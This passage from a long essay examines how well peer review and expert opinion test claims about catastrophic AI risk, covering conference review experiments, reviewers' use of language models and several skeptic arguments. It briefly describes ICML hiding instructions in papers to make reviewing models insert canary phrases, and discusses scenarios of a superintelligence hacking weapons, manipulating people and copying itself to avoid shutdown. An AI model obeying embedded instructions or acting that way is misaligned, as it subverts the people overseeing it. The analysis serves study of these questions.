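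In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, convened a panel of experts on the long-term future of AI. In its conclusion, which Yampolskiy quotes, the panel was skeptical of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors, and of "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". A legislator reading this in 2009 might well have reasoned that the panelists knew more about AI than anyone else, and that the matter was closed.

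The panelists had read earlier writing on the subject, which lends their conclusion some support, but it had not met the standard a reviewer would apply to a claim about an algorithm. The passage gives no probability and no argument that a critic could attack, and no experiment at the time could have proved it wrong. It attributes the opposing view to "futurists and science-fiction authors" without addressing the view itself.

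The society's record with algorithms did very little to support the panel's conclusion. It would have better supported a narrower claim, such as that no AI system in 2009 could redesign itself without human programmers. The panelists' colleagues built and tested AI systems, and any of those colleagues could have produced a counterexample.

The same reasoning applies to the survey medians. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research but may not be skilled at forecasting. Nobody has tested a 10% estimate of extinction the way researchers test an algorithm, so people who warn of catastrophe can't cite the field's record as support either. The surveys are good evidence of researchers' beliefs about the risk, but much poorer evidence of its size.

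Yampolskiy, by contrast, says that AI researchers who doubt the risk are often the wrong experts, just as someone who knows all about cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. He would rather listen to specialists in AI safety. But people who consider a risk negligible seldom make a career of preventing it, so safety specialists agree partly because of who chooses the work. Saeri and colleagues' 272 experts, who specialise in AI risk, judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe on the current course. Their judgement is worth considering, but a study of people who already work on AI risk cannot show whether their arguments would convince anyone else.

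## How well machine learning conferences check the papers they accept

In machine learning, conferences play the role that journals play in most other fields. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that computer science conferences review full papers and often have as much prestige as journals, or more. Anyone who cites the field's record as a reason to trust it is therefore relying largely on peer review at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Organisers have run experiments on that review with real submissions, so outsiders can judge it by more than its reputation.

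### From submission to decision

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues chaired NeurIPS in 2021 and describe its review process in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). The review took four months, and ICML follows much the same steps.

1. Authors submit an anonymous paper by a fixed deadline, with a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and societal impact. They may attach their code.
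2. Organisers assign the paper to reviewers, who are other researchers in the field. Under the NeurIPS guidelines for 2026, reviewers first bid on the papers they would like to read.
3. At least three reviewers each write a review and score the paper.
4. The authors have a week to reply, and can then carry on a discussion with the reviewers.
5. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, leads the reviewers' discussion and recommends a decision with written reasons.
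6. Senior area chairs compare borderline cases across the batches, and the program chairs who run the conference make the final decisions.

In 2021 the conference accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions, or 25.6%.

Reviewers do not see the authors' names, which guards against the bias towards prestigious affiliations that Peters and Ceci's experiment found at psychology journals. This protection is only partial, because the NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* for 2026 lets authors post a version with their names on it online. The handbook also bars people from reviewing the work of recent co-authors, their doctoral advisers or students, and colleagues at the same institution.

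The 2021 form asked reviewers to assess a paper's originality, quality, clarity and significance, and give an overall score from 1 to 10. Quality included technical soundness and whether the evidence supported the claims. Reviewers also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, and could choose 3, "fairly confident", without having carefully checked the mathematics. The form did not ask them to rerun any experiments. ICML's 2026 rules require reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but not its appendices, where authors often put proofs and experimental details.

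Conferences differ in how much of the review process they make public. In fully closed review, only the authors and the committee see the reviews. NeurIPS in 2021 kept submissions confidential during review, then published the reviews of accepted papers together with the authors' replies. Reviews of rejected papers stayed private unless the authors chose to publish them. ICLR goes further and lets other researchers comment publicly during review. Public review pages help anyone grading uptake, because they show the criticism and the reply together. Under the NeurIPS policy, though, the public is least likely to see the criticisms that led to a paper's rejection, and its authors can submit it to another conference, where the reviewers may not have seen them either.

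### Two committees for the same paper

If reviewers reliably recognise good work, two groups of them should pick roughly the same papers. In 2014 the NeurIPS program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of the 166 papers that completed the experiment, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and the committees disagreed on 43 (25.9%). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers, and the committees disagreed on 203 (23.0%).

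We can judge whether 23% is a lot by comparing it with how often two committees would disagree if they decided at random. If each committee accepts any given paper with probability p, independently of the other, the first accepts and the second rejects with probability p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so the committees disagree on a share 2p(1 − p) of the papers. If p is 0.225, that is 2 × 0.225 × 0.775, or about 35%.

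In 2021, the acceptance rate for the duplicated papers was 22.7%. Committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on 35.1% of them, and the real committees disagreed about two-thirds as often. The 2014 committees did slightly worse, disagreeing on 25.9% of papers against a random baseline of 37.5%, but that sample was small. Submissions grew more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that decisions had become noisier.

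The committees agreed on 77% of papers, while random committees would have agreed on 65%. Most of the agreement was on rejections, and only 99 papers were accepted by both committees. The analysis also counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those 118, the agreement rate falls to 73.4% and the chance baseline to 61.3%.

People were upset that 203 of the 401 acceptances made by the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 were for papers that only one committee accepted. If NeurIPS had reviewed everything again with new reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have been different, compared with about 77% if it had accepted papers at random.

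Much of this disagreement was over borderline papers. If we treat decisions that a chair had marked as open to change as compatible with the neighbouring decision, the disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. The organisers also asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the papers on which the committees had split, and received feedback on 99 of them. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper a borderline case that could have gone either way. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7% the chair said the other committee had been right. In some cases one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

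To explain the borderline cases, Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to divide each reviewer's score into three parts: the quality that all the paper's reviewers saw in it, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed the effect of harshness, the shared part and the personal part varied by almost the same amount (1.28 and 1.27), so about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Reviewers judge significance and originality as well as soundness, and reasonable people differ about what is significant.

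An outsider cannot tell whether accepted papers are correct from how often two committees agree. Committees that disagree about whether a result is exciting may both be right that it is correct, and agreement would not show that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers according to the length of each paper's reference list. They would also agree if all the reviewers shared a mistaken background assumption, so experiments that compare committees cannot detect the blind spots that worry Longino.

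Rejection also doesn't keep a paper out of the literature. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 427 had appeared at other venues, many of them prestigious. One had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Review scores had no significant correlation with later citations among accepted papers, and a weak one (0.22) among rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence, not truth, but an outsider can still infer fairly little about a single paper from its acceptance at NeurIPS.

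### Reviewing with and without language models

Both experiments predate ChatGPT, and conferences have since become much larger. Kim and colleagues report that submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, a general AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. To find enough reviewers, ICML requires qualified authors to review other people's papers. Overloaded reviewers are tempted to let a language model do some of the work.

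ICML 2026 tested two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative policy banned any use of them in reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and to polish their own text, but not to evaluate the paper or draft the review. For 16,877 papers, the authors said either policy was acceptable. The organisers moved a random 10% of these papers to the conservative policy and compared them with the rest.

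The choice of policy made almost no difference to decisions. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers in the conservative group and 26.5% in the permissive group, and the mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better. A second comparison, which randomised the reviewers, also found no difference in scores across 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

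Many reviewers broke the rules on language models. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the conservative policy admitted using one. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, such as drafting part of a review or asking for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers who acknowledged doubtful use often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed. The true rates may be higher, because the survey left out reviewers the organisers had already caught and overrepresented those with awards for good reviewing.

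To catch reviewers who broke the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the papers for any language model reading the file to include two odd phrases in its output. The phrases appeared in about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, and ICML rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had broken the ban. A detector of machine-written text suggested far more use. It classed only 52.2% of the reviews on papers under the conservative policy as human-written, against 37.0% under the permissive one. These figures are rough, because such detectors often class human reviews polished by a model as machine-written.

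This rule-breaking limits what the near-zero effect can show. The experiment compared two policies, and many reviewers used language models under both. The detector found more human-written reviews among people randomly assigned to the ban (48.2% against 35.4%), so the policies changed behaviour to some extent. A conference choosing between these two rules has good evidence that the choice will have little effect on acceptance rates. But one group could have let through more mistakes at the same acceptance rate, and the organisers did not measure how many errors reviewers caught.

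The share of machine-written reviews may be lower at ICLR than at ICML. Voss (2026), in the news report *56.5% Score Drift*, cites an estimate that about 21% of the 76,139 reviews for the 2026 conference were machine-written, but warns that this is hard to verify.

Authors use AI tools too. NeurIPS ran an AI-text detector over the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a technical result. The detector found substantial AI use throughout the text of 273 of them (28.2%), though this does not mean a model wrote every word. A position paper usually has no score that reviewers can compare with a rival's, so reviewers depend heavily on the author having thought the argument through.

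### Errors that reviewers miss

Kim and colleagues cite an experiment that tested reviewers at a major machine learning conference by planting a flaw. Only one of 79 human reviews identified it. That is a dismal result, but one test can't establish how often reviewers miss flaws, because this one may have been unusually hard to spot.

In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues looked for mistakes in papers that had already passed review. They built a checker from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and told it to report only objective errors, such as wrong formulas or tables that contradict the text. They ran it on 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and it flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. The average number of mistakes flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

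The researchers then examined 316 of the mistakes the checker flagged themselves and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. To see how much the checker missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. The real number of mistakes may therefore be higher than the checker's count.

Most of the mistakes were minor, and readers can usually work out what a mislabelled table shows. But the checker flagged 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers for at least one mistake that might affect how readers interpret or reproduce the work. One ICLR paper, for example, overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. The rise over time also appeared when the researchers considered only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, so longer appendices cannot fully explain it. Authors may be writing more hastily, reviewers may be reading less carefully, or both. The researchers cannot separate these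 explanations because they did not count the mistakes that reviewers caught.

If language models find so many errors, conferences could use them as extra reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. He did not measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well partly by flagging many passages that had no errors.

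Finding errors is also different from deciding what to accept. Verma and colleagues asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. The conference had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions, but four of the models accepted nearly all the papers they reviewed, and the other two accepted about two-thirds.

For its 2026 conference, AAAI added one review written by a language model, labelled as such, to the human reviews of 22,977 papers. Biswas (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, reports that the system detected scientific weaknesses much better than a simple request to a language model did. By Verma's account, about half of the committee members and chairs who answered a survey agreed that it found problems human reviewers would have missed, though respondents also said it overemphasised minor points. NeurIPS is running a randomised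 trial in 2026 that compares unassisted reviewing with two forms of AI assistance. ICML instead offered authors automated feedback on about 4,500 papers before its 2026 deadline, without showing it to reviewers. These tools may well catch many of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues counted, but it is less clear that they would question an assumption the whole field shares, since they were trained on what the field and everyone else had written.

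### What happens when a published paper is wrong

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that conferences mostly do not correct mistakes in papers they have accepted. Journals can publish corrections and force retractions, but the big conferences, they say, have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no standard way to attach a correction to one. Authors decide whether to withdraw a paper, and by custom they rarely do.

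Critics often publish where few people will notice. In 2022, ICML gave an award to a paper that claimed condensing a training dataset protects the privacy of the people in it. Carlini and colleagues replied in a preprint that the method gave no better privacy than a naive alternative. Another researcher found that a widely noticed training method had beaten its rival only because its inventors had set up the rival badly. He posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, saying that the research community would not value one. Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced. Readers can learn this only by piecing together comments scattered across the internet.

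Comments on open review pages have not solved the problem either. Schaeffer posted evidence that an ICLR 2025 submission had suppressed contrary results. The area chair rejected the paper, but someone higher up overruled the decision and the conference gave it a spotlight presentation. This is Schaeffer's account, and he and his co-authors acknowledge that their anecdotes probably have another side. They rely on anecdotes because peer-reviewed evidence about criticism after publication is scarce. Several of them have written refutations of this kind, so they have an interest in seeing such work rewarded. Still, their examples are specific enough for readers to check.

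They propose a separate conference track for papers that challenge earlier ones. Independent reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous and concerned something important, the original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper it criticised. This would provide much of what Levisohn asks of a venue, including esteem for criticism. NeurIPS created a similar track for datasets in 2021 because its main track offered too little incentive to work on them.

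One objection to a separate track for refutations is that important ones already get into the main programme. A few do, and one from 2021 won an award, but the proposers say that reviewers who never cared about the original paper tend to be indifferent to its refutation. Another objection is that the track would attract quarrels and nit-picking, which the proposers hope strict criteria would prevent. Refutations can also be wrong. The critics of one defence against adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a model) had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. That seems a reason to review refutations properly, which doesn't happen on social media.

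Conferences already support some checking of published results. ICLR hosted a challenge to reproduce published results in 2018 and 2019, which grew into a conference of its own, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* invites reproductions and certifies them. Under the 2026 NeurIPS handbook, authors can label a submission as a negative result, though the bar will be high. The handbook also allows NeurIPS to revoke a paper's publication for breaches of its ethics code, even after the conference, but this would not cover an honest paper with a false theorem.

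Machine learning has a strong venue for criticism before publication, when authors have good reason to respond because they want their paper accepted. After publication, the venues are weaker and authors have little obligation to respond. An author who ignores a sound refutation (grade 0 on the scale of uptake) keeps the publication and usually the citations.

### What reuse can check

A defender of the conferences could accept all of this and reply that the main check comes from other researchers using the work, not from review. Results are easier to test in machine learning than in most fields. Researchers share code, test their methods on public benchmarks, and build on one another's work within months. If someone publishes a method that is supposed to train models in half the time, hundreds of people will download it, and most will drop it within a week if it doesn't work. They don't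 need a committee's permission, and they don't care who wrote the paper.

This is a good defence, and it explains how the field could progress so rapidly with such noisy reviewing. Its weakness is that people who drop a method rarely announce it, so the next group loses a week on it too. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent papers in 2021 and concluded that many of the new algorithms were not the improvements claimed. Some of the papers were six years old by then. Shared benchmarks did not prevent this, because a method can outscore its rivals through luck or because they were badly tuned, as well as by being better.

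Reuse is a much poorer check on mathematics. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a formula for how far a language model's output shifts when someone samples several answers and keeps the best. Later papers built on the formula, but it turned out to give only a loose upper limit, not the exact value. An error like this can survive a lot of reuse because nothing visibly breaks, and each paper that relies on the formula makes it look better established.

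Rerunning an experiment also does not test the conclusion drawn from it. Several papers, including one in *Nature*, predicted that AI models would quickly degrade as they trained on the output of earlier models. Critics, some of whom also co-wrote the proposal for a refutations track, pointed out that the experiments had trained each new model only on the output of the one before. When the critics mixed in real data, as a developer would, most of the degradation disappeared. Running the original code again would have reproduced the original results without revealing this problem.

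*From Model Performance to Claim* (Kou, 2024) distinguishes between replicating a model's performance and replicating what its authors say about it. In Kou's example, researchers claim that their system detects misinformation with 95% accuracy and that it reduces the workload of human moderators. Someone who repeats the work gets only 85% accuracy but finds that the workload still falls, so the second claim holds even though the first does not. The reverse could also happen, with the accuracy replicated but no reduction in workload. Kou cites an analysis of 100 papers from leading conferences in which authors argued carefully for the performance of their methods but rarely for the social benefits they mentioned.

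So the defence works best for claims that a method achieves a certain result on a certain task, and fairly well, after some delay, for claims that it beats the alternatives. It offers much less support for proofs, explanations of why a method works, and claims about effects on society. A quick test of whether it covers a claim is whether anyone's work would have failed by now if the claim were false. If a training method were not faster as claimed, the work of everyone who adopted it would have failed, but nobody's work would have failed yet because of a false claim that future AI systems will not cause a catastrophe.

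## Whether the case against catastrophic risk has been peer reviewed

Since nobody's work has failed yet because of a false claim that AI is safe, critics and referees have to test that claim. Referees miss a lot, as the conference experiments showed, but they usually make an author spell out an argument and address a few objections before publication. Whether the case against catastrophic risk has had even that much scrutiny depends on where skeptics have published it.

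### Where skeptics publish

Many have made the case against catastrophic risk on X or LinkedIn, where nobody checks claims before they are posted. Journalists may confirm a quotation from an interview but seldom test the reasoning behind it. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2016 news story in which Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice an AI driving them extinct and turn off the computers. By 2023 Schmidt was warning that AI could kill many people, mainly through malicious use.

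Editors, rather than peer reviewers, approve opinion pieces. *Nature* published an editorial in 2023 urging people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Some readers may have trusted it as much as the journal's research papers, though editorials do not go through the same review. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), an essay in the magazine Noema by Blake Richards and three co-authors, called extinction by rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario". Steven Pinker's popular book *Enlightenment Now* says the way to deal with the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer is not to build one. Popular books get more editing than essays, but their publishers seldom send them to referees.

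Preprint servers do not referee papers, but authors often present the same work at a conference. In February 2016, the computer scientist Toby Walsh posted "The Singularity May Never Be Near" as a preprint and presented it at a conference. The paper gave six arguments that runaway AI progress is possible but unlikely. Yampolskiy (2017) examined all six in *The Singularity May Be Near* and reached similar conclusions, but thought the singularity more likely.

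Research institutes publish long essays that look much like papers. The best known is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025 as part of a project on AI and democratic freedoms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In the newsletter version, they thank readers for "extensive feedback" on drafts and announce a book. Scrutiny continued after publication, for example in a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work.

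Narayanan and Kapoor say they are stating a worldview "rather than defending a proposition", and that they have not tried to answer counterarguments point by point or quantify probabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call their view almost tautological and add that people with the opposite worldview feel the same way about theirs. These statements are candid, but they give critics little to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't dismiss catastrophic risk outright, since they recommend that governments prepare for it by making society more resilient.

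NeurIPS and ICML both referee position papers, so a machine learning researcher could submit an argument to either one that the risk is negligible. It isn't clear how closely the reviewers would examine a forecast about society. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) say in *Dead Zone of Accountability* that even papers in the applied tracks of leading conferences tend to rely on benchmark scores alone.

Philosophy journals are better suited to reviewing the case, since their referees assess arguments professionally. In January 2025, Swoboda and colleagues remarked that, with some exceptions, very little scholarly work developed the case systematically. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Their remark is a reasonable impression from people who know the debate, but not a measurement, since they gave no search terms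 or count. They cited no position papers from the two conferences, and they overlooked Thorstad's 2024 paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, citing Thorstad only for a blog post.

### Three popular arguments

To fill the gap, Swoboda and colleagues took three arguments from the popular media, wrote out their premises and assessed them. The journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published their analysis in March 2026.

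The distraction argument is that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI does now. Besides the claim about investment discussed earlier, it rests on the premises that such talk gives technology executives influence over policy and turns politicians' attention towards future AI. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for these premises either. Executives also dominated policy on tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, which suggests he had not been distracted from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs may exist. Their evidence that interest in present harms has not declined comes largely from a blog post, so their rebuttal isn't much better documented than the argument.

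According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten our existence only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, greed or poor foresight. Its proponents conclude that, because we already have good reasons to guard against those failings, we need not devote many resources to AI takeover scenarios. But this doesn't follow unless guarding against the failings is enough to prevent catastrophe, and we may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that failings are always necessary. Researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could call that a failure of collective foresight, but by that standard every technological accident comes from human frailty, and the premise no longer helps us decide what to do.

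According to the checkpoints argument, humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. We could decline to build it, keep it away from weapons, avoid automating the whole economy, or switch it off. Richards and his co-authors add that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, and so would want to preserve us. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could hack its way to weapons, manipulate people into helping it, and copy itself to other machines before anyone switched it off. They think declining to build one is more promising, but that requires people to recognise the danger in time and cooperate. When they wrote, no leading AI company had joined the pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

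Swoboda and colleagues' reply to the argument that people could switch the system off depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. If a system greatly exceeds humans at nearly everything, including persuasion and planning, it will probably outwit whoever is responsible for switching it off. Someone who doubts that such a system can exist, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, has no reason to accept this reply. Swoboda and colleagues also say that they did not aim to represent individual critics' views faithfully, so refuting a reconstructed argument does not show that Pinker or Richards has no better one.

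### Two meanings of intelligence

One of the exceptions Swoboda and colleagues mention is a paper by two philosophers. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)

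Together these premises seem to imply that we could face an uncontrollable system whose goals are fatal to us. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first it means general intelligence, like a human's but greater. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If the meaning changes, the conclusion doesn't follow.

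They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether counting them was worthwhile, so why couldn't a superintelligent machine?

If both concern instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. A chess program can beat anyone without any information about the world beyond the board. To threaten humanity, it would have to reason about that world and realise that it would win more often with more electricity and no living opponents. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think of this could not also think that some things matter more than winning.

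This is a good question, and the standard argument as Müller and Cannon state it contains no answer to it. But a system that can reconsider its goals might not do so, or might reconsider them and keep them. Müller and Cannon point out that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. A machine that did this only sometimes would not reassure anyone who had to live with it. They also discuss a system that knows what is right but has no motivation to do it, and say that anyone relying on this possibility needs to argue for it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

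The paper faced a fair amount of criticism before it appeared. The journal *Ratio* accepted it after revisions. The acknowledgements also list reviewers for a second journal, *Analysis*, and Häggström himself, who had commented on a draft. Cannon then posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, under the title *is the argument that ai is an xrisk valid*, hoping readers would catch mistakes.

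Müller and Cannon conclude that there is not yet a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI. They add that they may be wrong, that badly designed or misused instrumental AI could perhaps cause a catastrophe, and that existential risk from AI is "worth investigating".

### Whether intelligence could explode

Thorstad, also a philosopher, attacks the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This is the singularity hypothesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version uses a simple formula, in which *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the design effort going into improving it, and *R* is recalcitrance, the effort that each further gain requires:

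rate of change of *I* = *O* / *R*

Suppose the system does its own design work, so that *O* grows in proportion to *I*. If *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* falls as 1/*I*, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to *I*² and becomes infinite in a finite time. In Bostrom's example, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. By comparison, something that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

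Everything therefore depends on whether improvements get easier or harder to find. Thorstad has several reasons to expect them to get harder:

- Research usually finds the easy ideas first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s it produced less than one.
- A single bottleneck can hold back a whole system. If nine-tenths of a program's running time shrinks to nothing and the rest stays the same, the program runs only ten times faster.
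- Physical limits close off some routes. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom.
- Performance has grown more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains.

Bostrom's case that *R* will fall relies on Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. He supposes that capacity doubled while the effort behind it stayed about constant. Thorstad cites economists who estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the pace only by spending vastly more. On that evidence, *R* was rising. Doubling the number of transistors also doesn't mean doubling intelligence. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would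 say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

This is a strong case against Bostrom's timetable. It is weaker against the possibility that AI becomes dangerous at all, because diminishing returns imply that growth will slow but don't establish how capable systems will be by then. Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and an advance of that size may be enough for some of the dangers people worry about. His claim about performance is also open to new evidence. He invited his opponents to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had.

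Thorstad says that some newer arguments for existential risk do not depend on the singularity hypothesis. He thinks their proponents must work harder to show that AI could take control, that it could destroy humanity, and that anyone needs to act now. This doesn't show that they will fail to do so.

Some of the effect of refereeing is visible in Thorstad's paper. In a footnote he thanks an anonymous referee for pressing him to discuss scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. The abstract of the working paper, Thorstad (2022), called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the journal version calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend. He doesn't say who prompted the change. Müller and Cannon are similarly restrained, and neither paper concludes that catastrophic risk as a whole is negligible.

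### How to count the papers fairly

Two papers are not enough to show how much refereed work exists, and a careless count could produce almost any number. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy surveyed many skeptical claims, but sorted them "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which judges the claims wrong before the reader has seen the arguments. Yampolskiy's earlier survey drew complaints even from LessWrong readers. A commenter on *Roman Yampolskiy posted a preprint for "AI Risk Skepticism"* objected to its biased rhetoric and doubted that its citations would be useful if they had been chosen with the same bias.

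A fair count needs search terms that both sides use, such as "artificial intelligence" together with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk", "extinction", "superintelligence" or "singularity". "Doomerism" and "risk denial" would each favour one side's vocabulary. Searching only titles for "existential risk" finds Müller and Cannon but misses Thorstad, whose paper discusses existential risk without mentioning it in the title.

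The next step is to set a rule for which papers to include, before anyone looks at the results. The rule could admit papers refereed by a journal, conference or position-paper track, and sort them by their main conclusion. Papers that argue the risk is negligible should go in one group, and papers that find fault with an argument for the risk in another. Müller and Cannon belong in the second group, and so does Thorstad. Two people who disagree about AI should sort the papers separately and publish the cases on which they differ.

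The same search should cover papers that assert the risk, again separating those that argue it is substantial from those that defend or review an argument. *Artificial intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) is a journal article that reviews two influential arguments for catastrophic risk, and its topic alone should not make it count as asserting the risk. The search would also exclude much of the best-known writing that does assert it. For example, Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, which Swoboda and colleagues cite repeatedly, appears in their references as a preprint.

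People who find an idea silly seldom spend a year writing a paper against it. If a fair count found few peer-reviewed papers dismissing catastrophic risk, that would show only that referees have rarely tested the claim that the risk is negligible, not that the risk is real.

### Whether anyone needs a refereed paper to disbelieve

Many skeptics would say that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. In their view, anyone who predicts the end of humanity has to prove it, and others can disbelieve the prediction without publishing a paper. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs an argument of this kind by the investor Marc Andreessen. He holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof and that the claims about AI cannot be tested. He also finds it contradictory to imagine a machine that can destroy the world but blindly follows a rule. He concludes that the arguments for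 existential risk are unfounded speculation. Müller and Cannon examine a similar apparent contradiction, but they recommend further investigation.

The reply is a sound defence of withholding belief. Someone who merely finds the arguments for catastrophe weak does not need to publish a paper to justify not accepting them.

The reply doesn't justify saying that the risk is close to zero. By Bayes' rule, after hearing an argument we should multiply the odds we gave a claim by a factor for the strength of the evidence. A worthless argument has a factor of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose two people both consider the case for catastrophe worthless, but one started out thinking the risk was 1 in 10 and the other 1 in a million. Hearing the case changes neither estimate. The second person's confidence comes entirely from the starting estimate, which needs its own defence.

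Calling the claim extraordinary does not supply that defence. Thorstad uses "extraordinary" to mean having a low prior probability, so calling catastrophe extraordinary just repeats that it is unlikely. Whether a prospect sounds extraordinary also depends on how we describe it. "Machines will kill everyone" sounds extraordinary, but so does "people will keep control forever of machines far more capable than they are". Saying that the prediction can't be tested doesn't help either, because its denial can't be tested.

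Thorstad improves on the slogan by giving reasons from the history of research to think the singularity hypothesis is unlikely. Those reasons can justify a low probability for that hypothesis, but not for catastrophic risk in general. If a catastrophe could happen in several ways, its total probability is at least as high as that of the most likely one. Someone who puts the total near zero therefore also needs a reason to rule out slower routes and deliberate misuse.

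If a legislator hears that catastrophe is "unproven", she learns at most that the arguments so far should not raise her estimate of the risk. She still doesn't know whether to plan for a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in a million.

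## Published exchanges between academic skeptics and safety researchers

A legislator who wants to know how large the risk from AI is could learn a lot from written exchanges between skeptics and safety researchers, since each side has a motive to find the weakest step in the other's argument. An outsider can also use these exchanges to judge how well each side takes criticism into account. Few such exchanges exist because many objections never get a reply.

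### A survey that left out the question of danger

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity* in *MIT Technology Review*. He was responding to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which drew on surveys of researchers to discuss when human-level AI might arrive. Etzioni thought those surveys had asked the wrong people, so he surveyed the fellows of AAAI, the society whose 2009 panel had doubted that people would lose control of AI.

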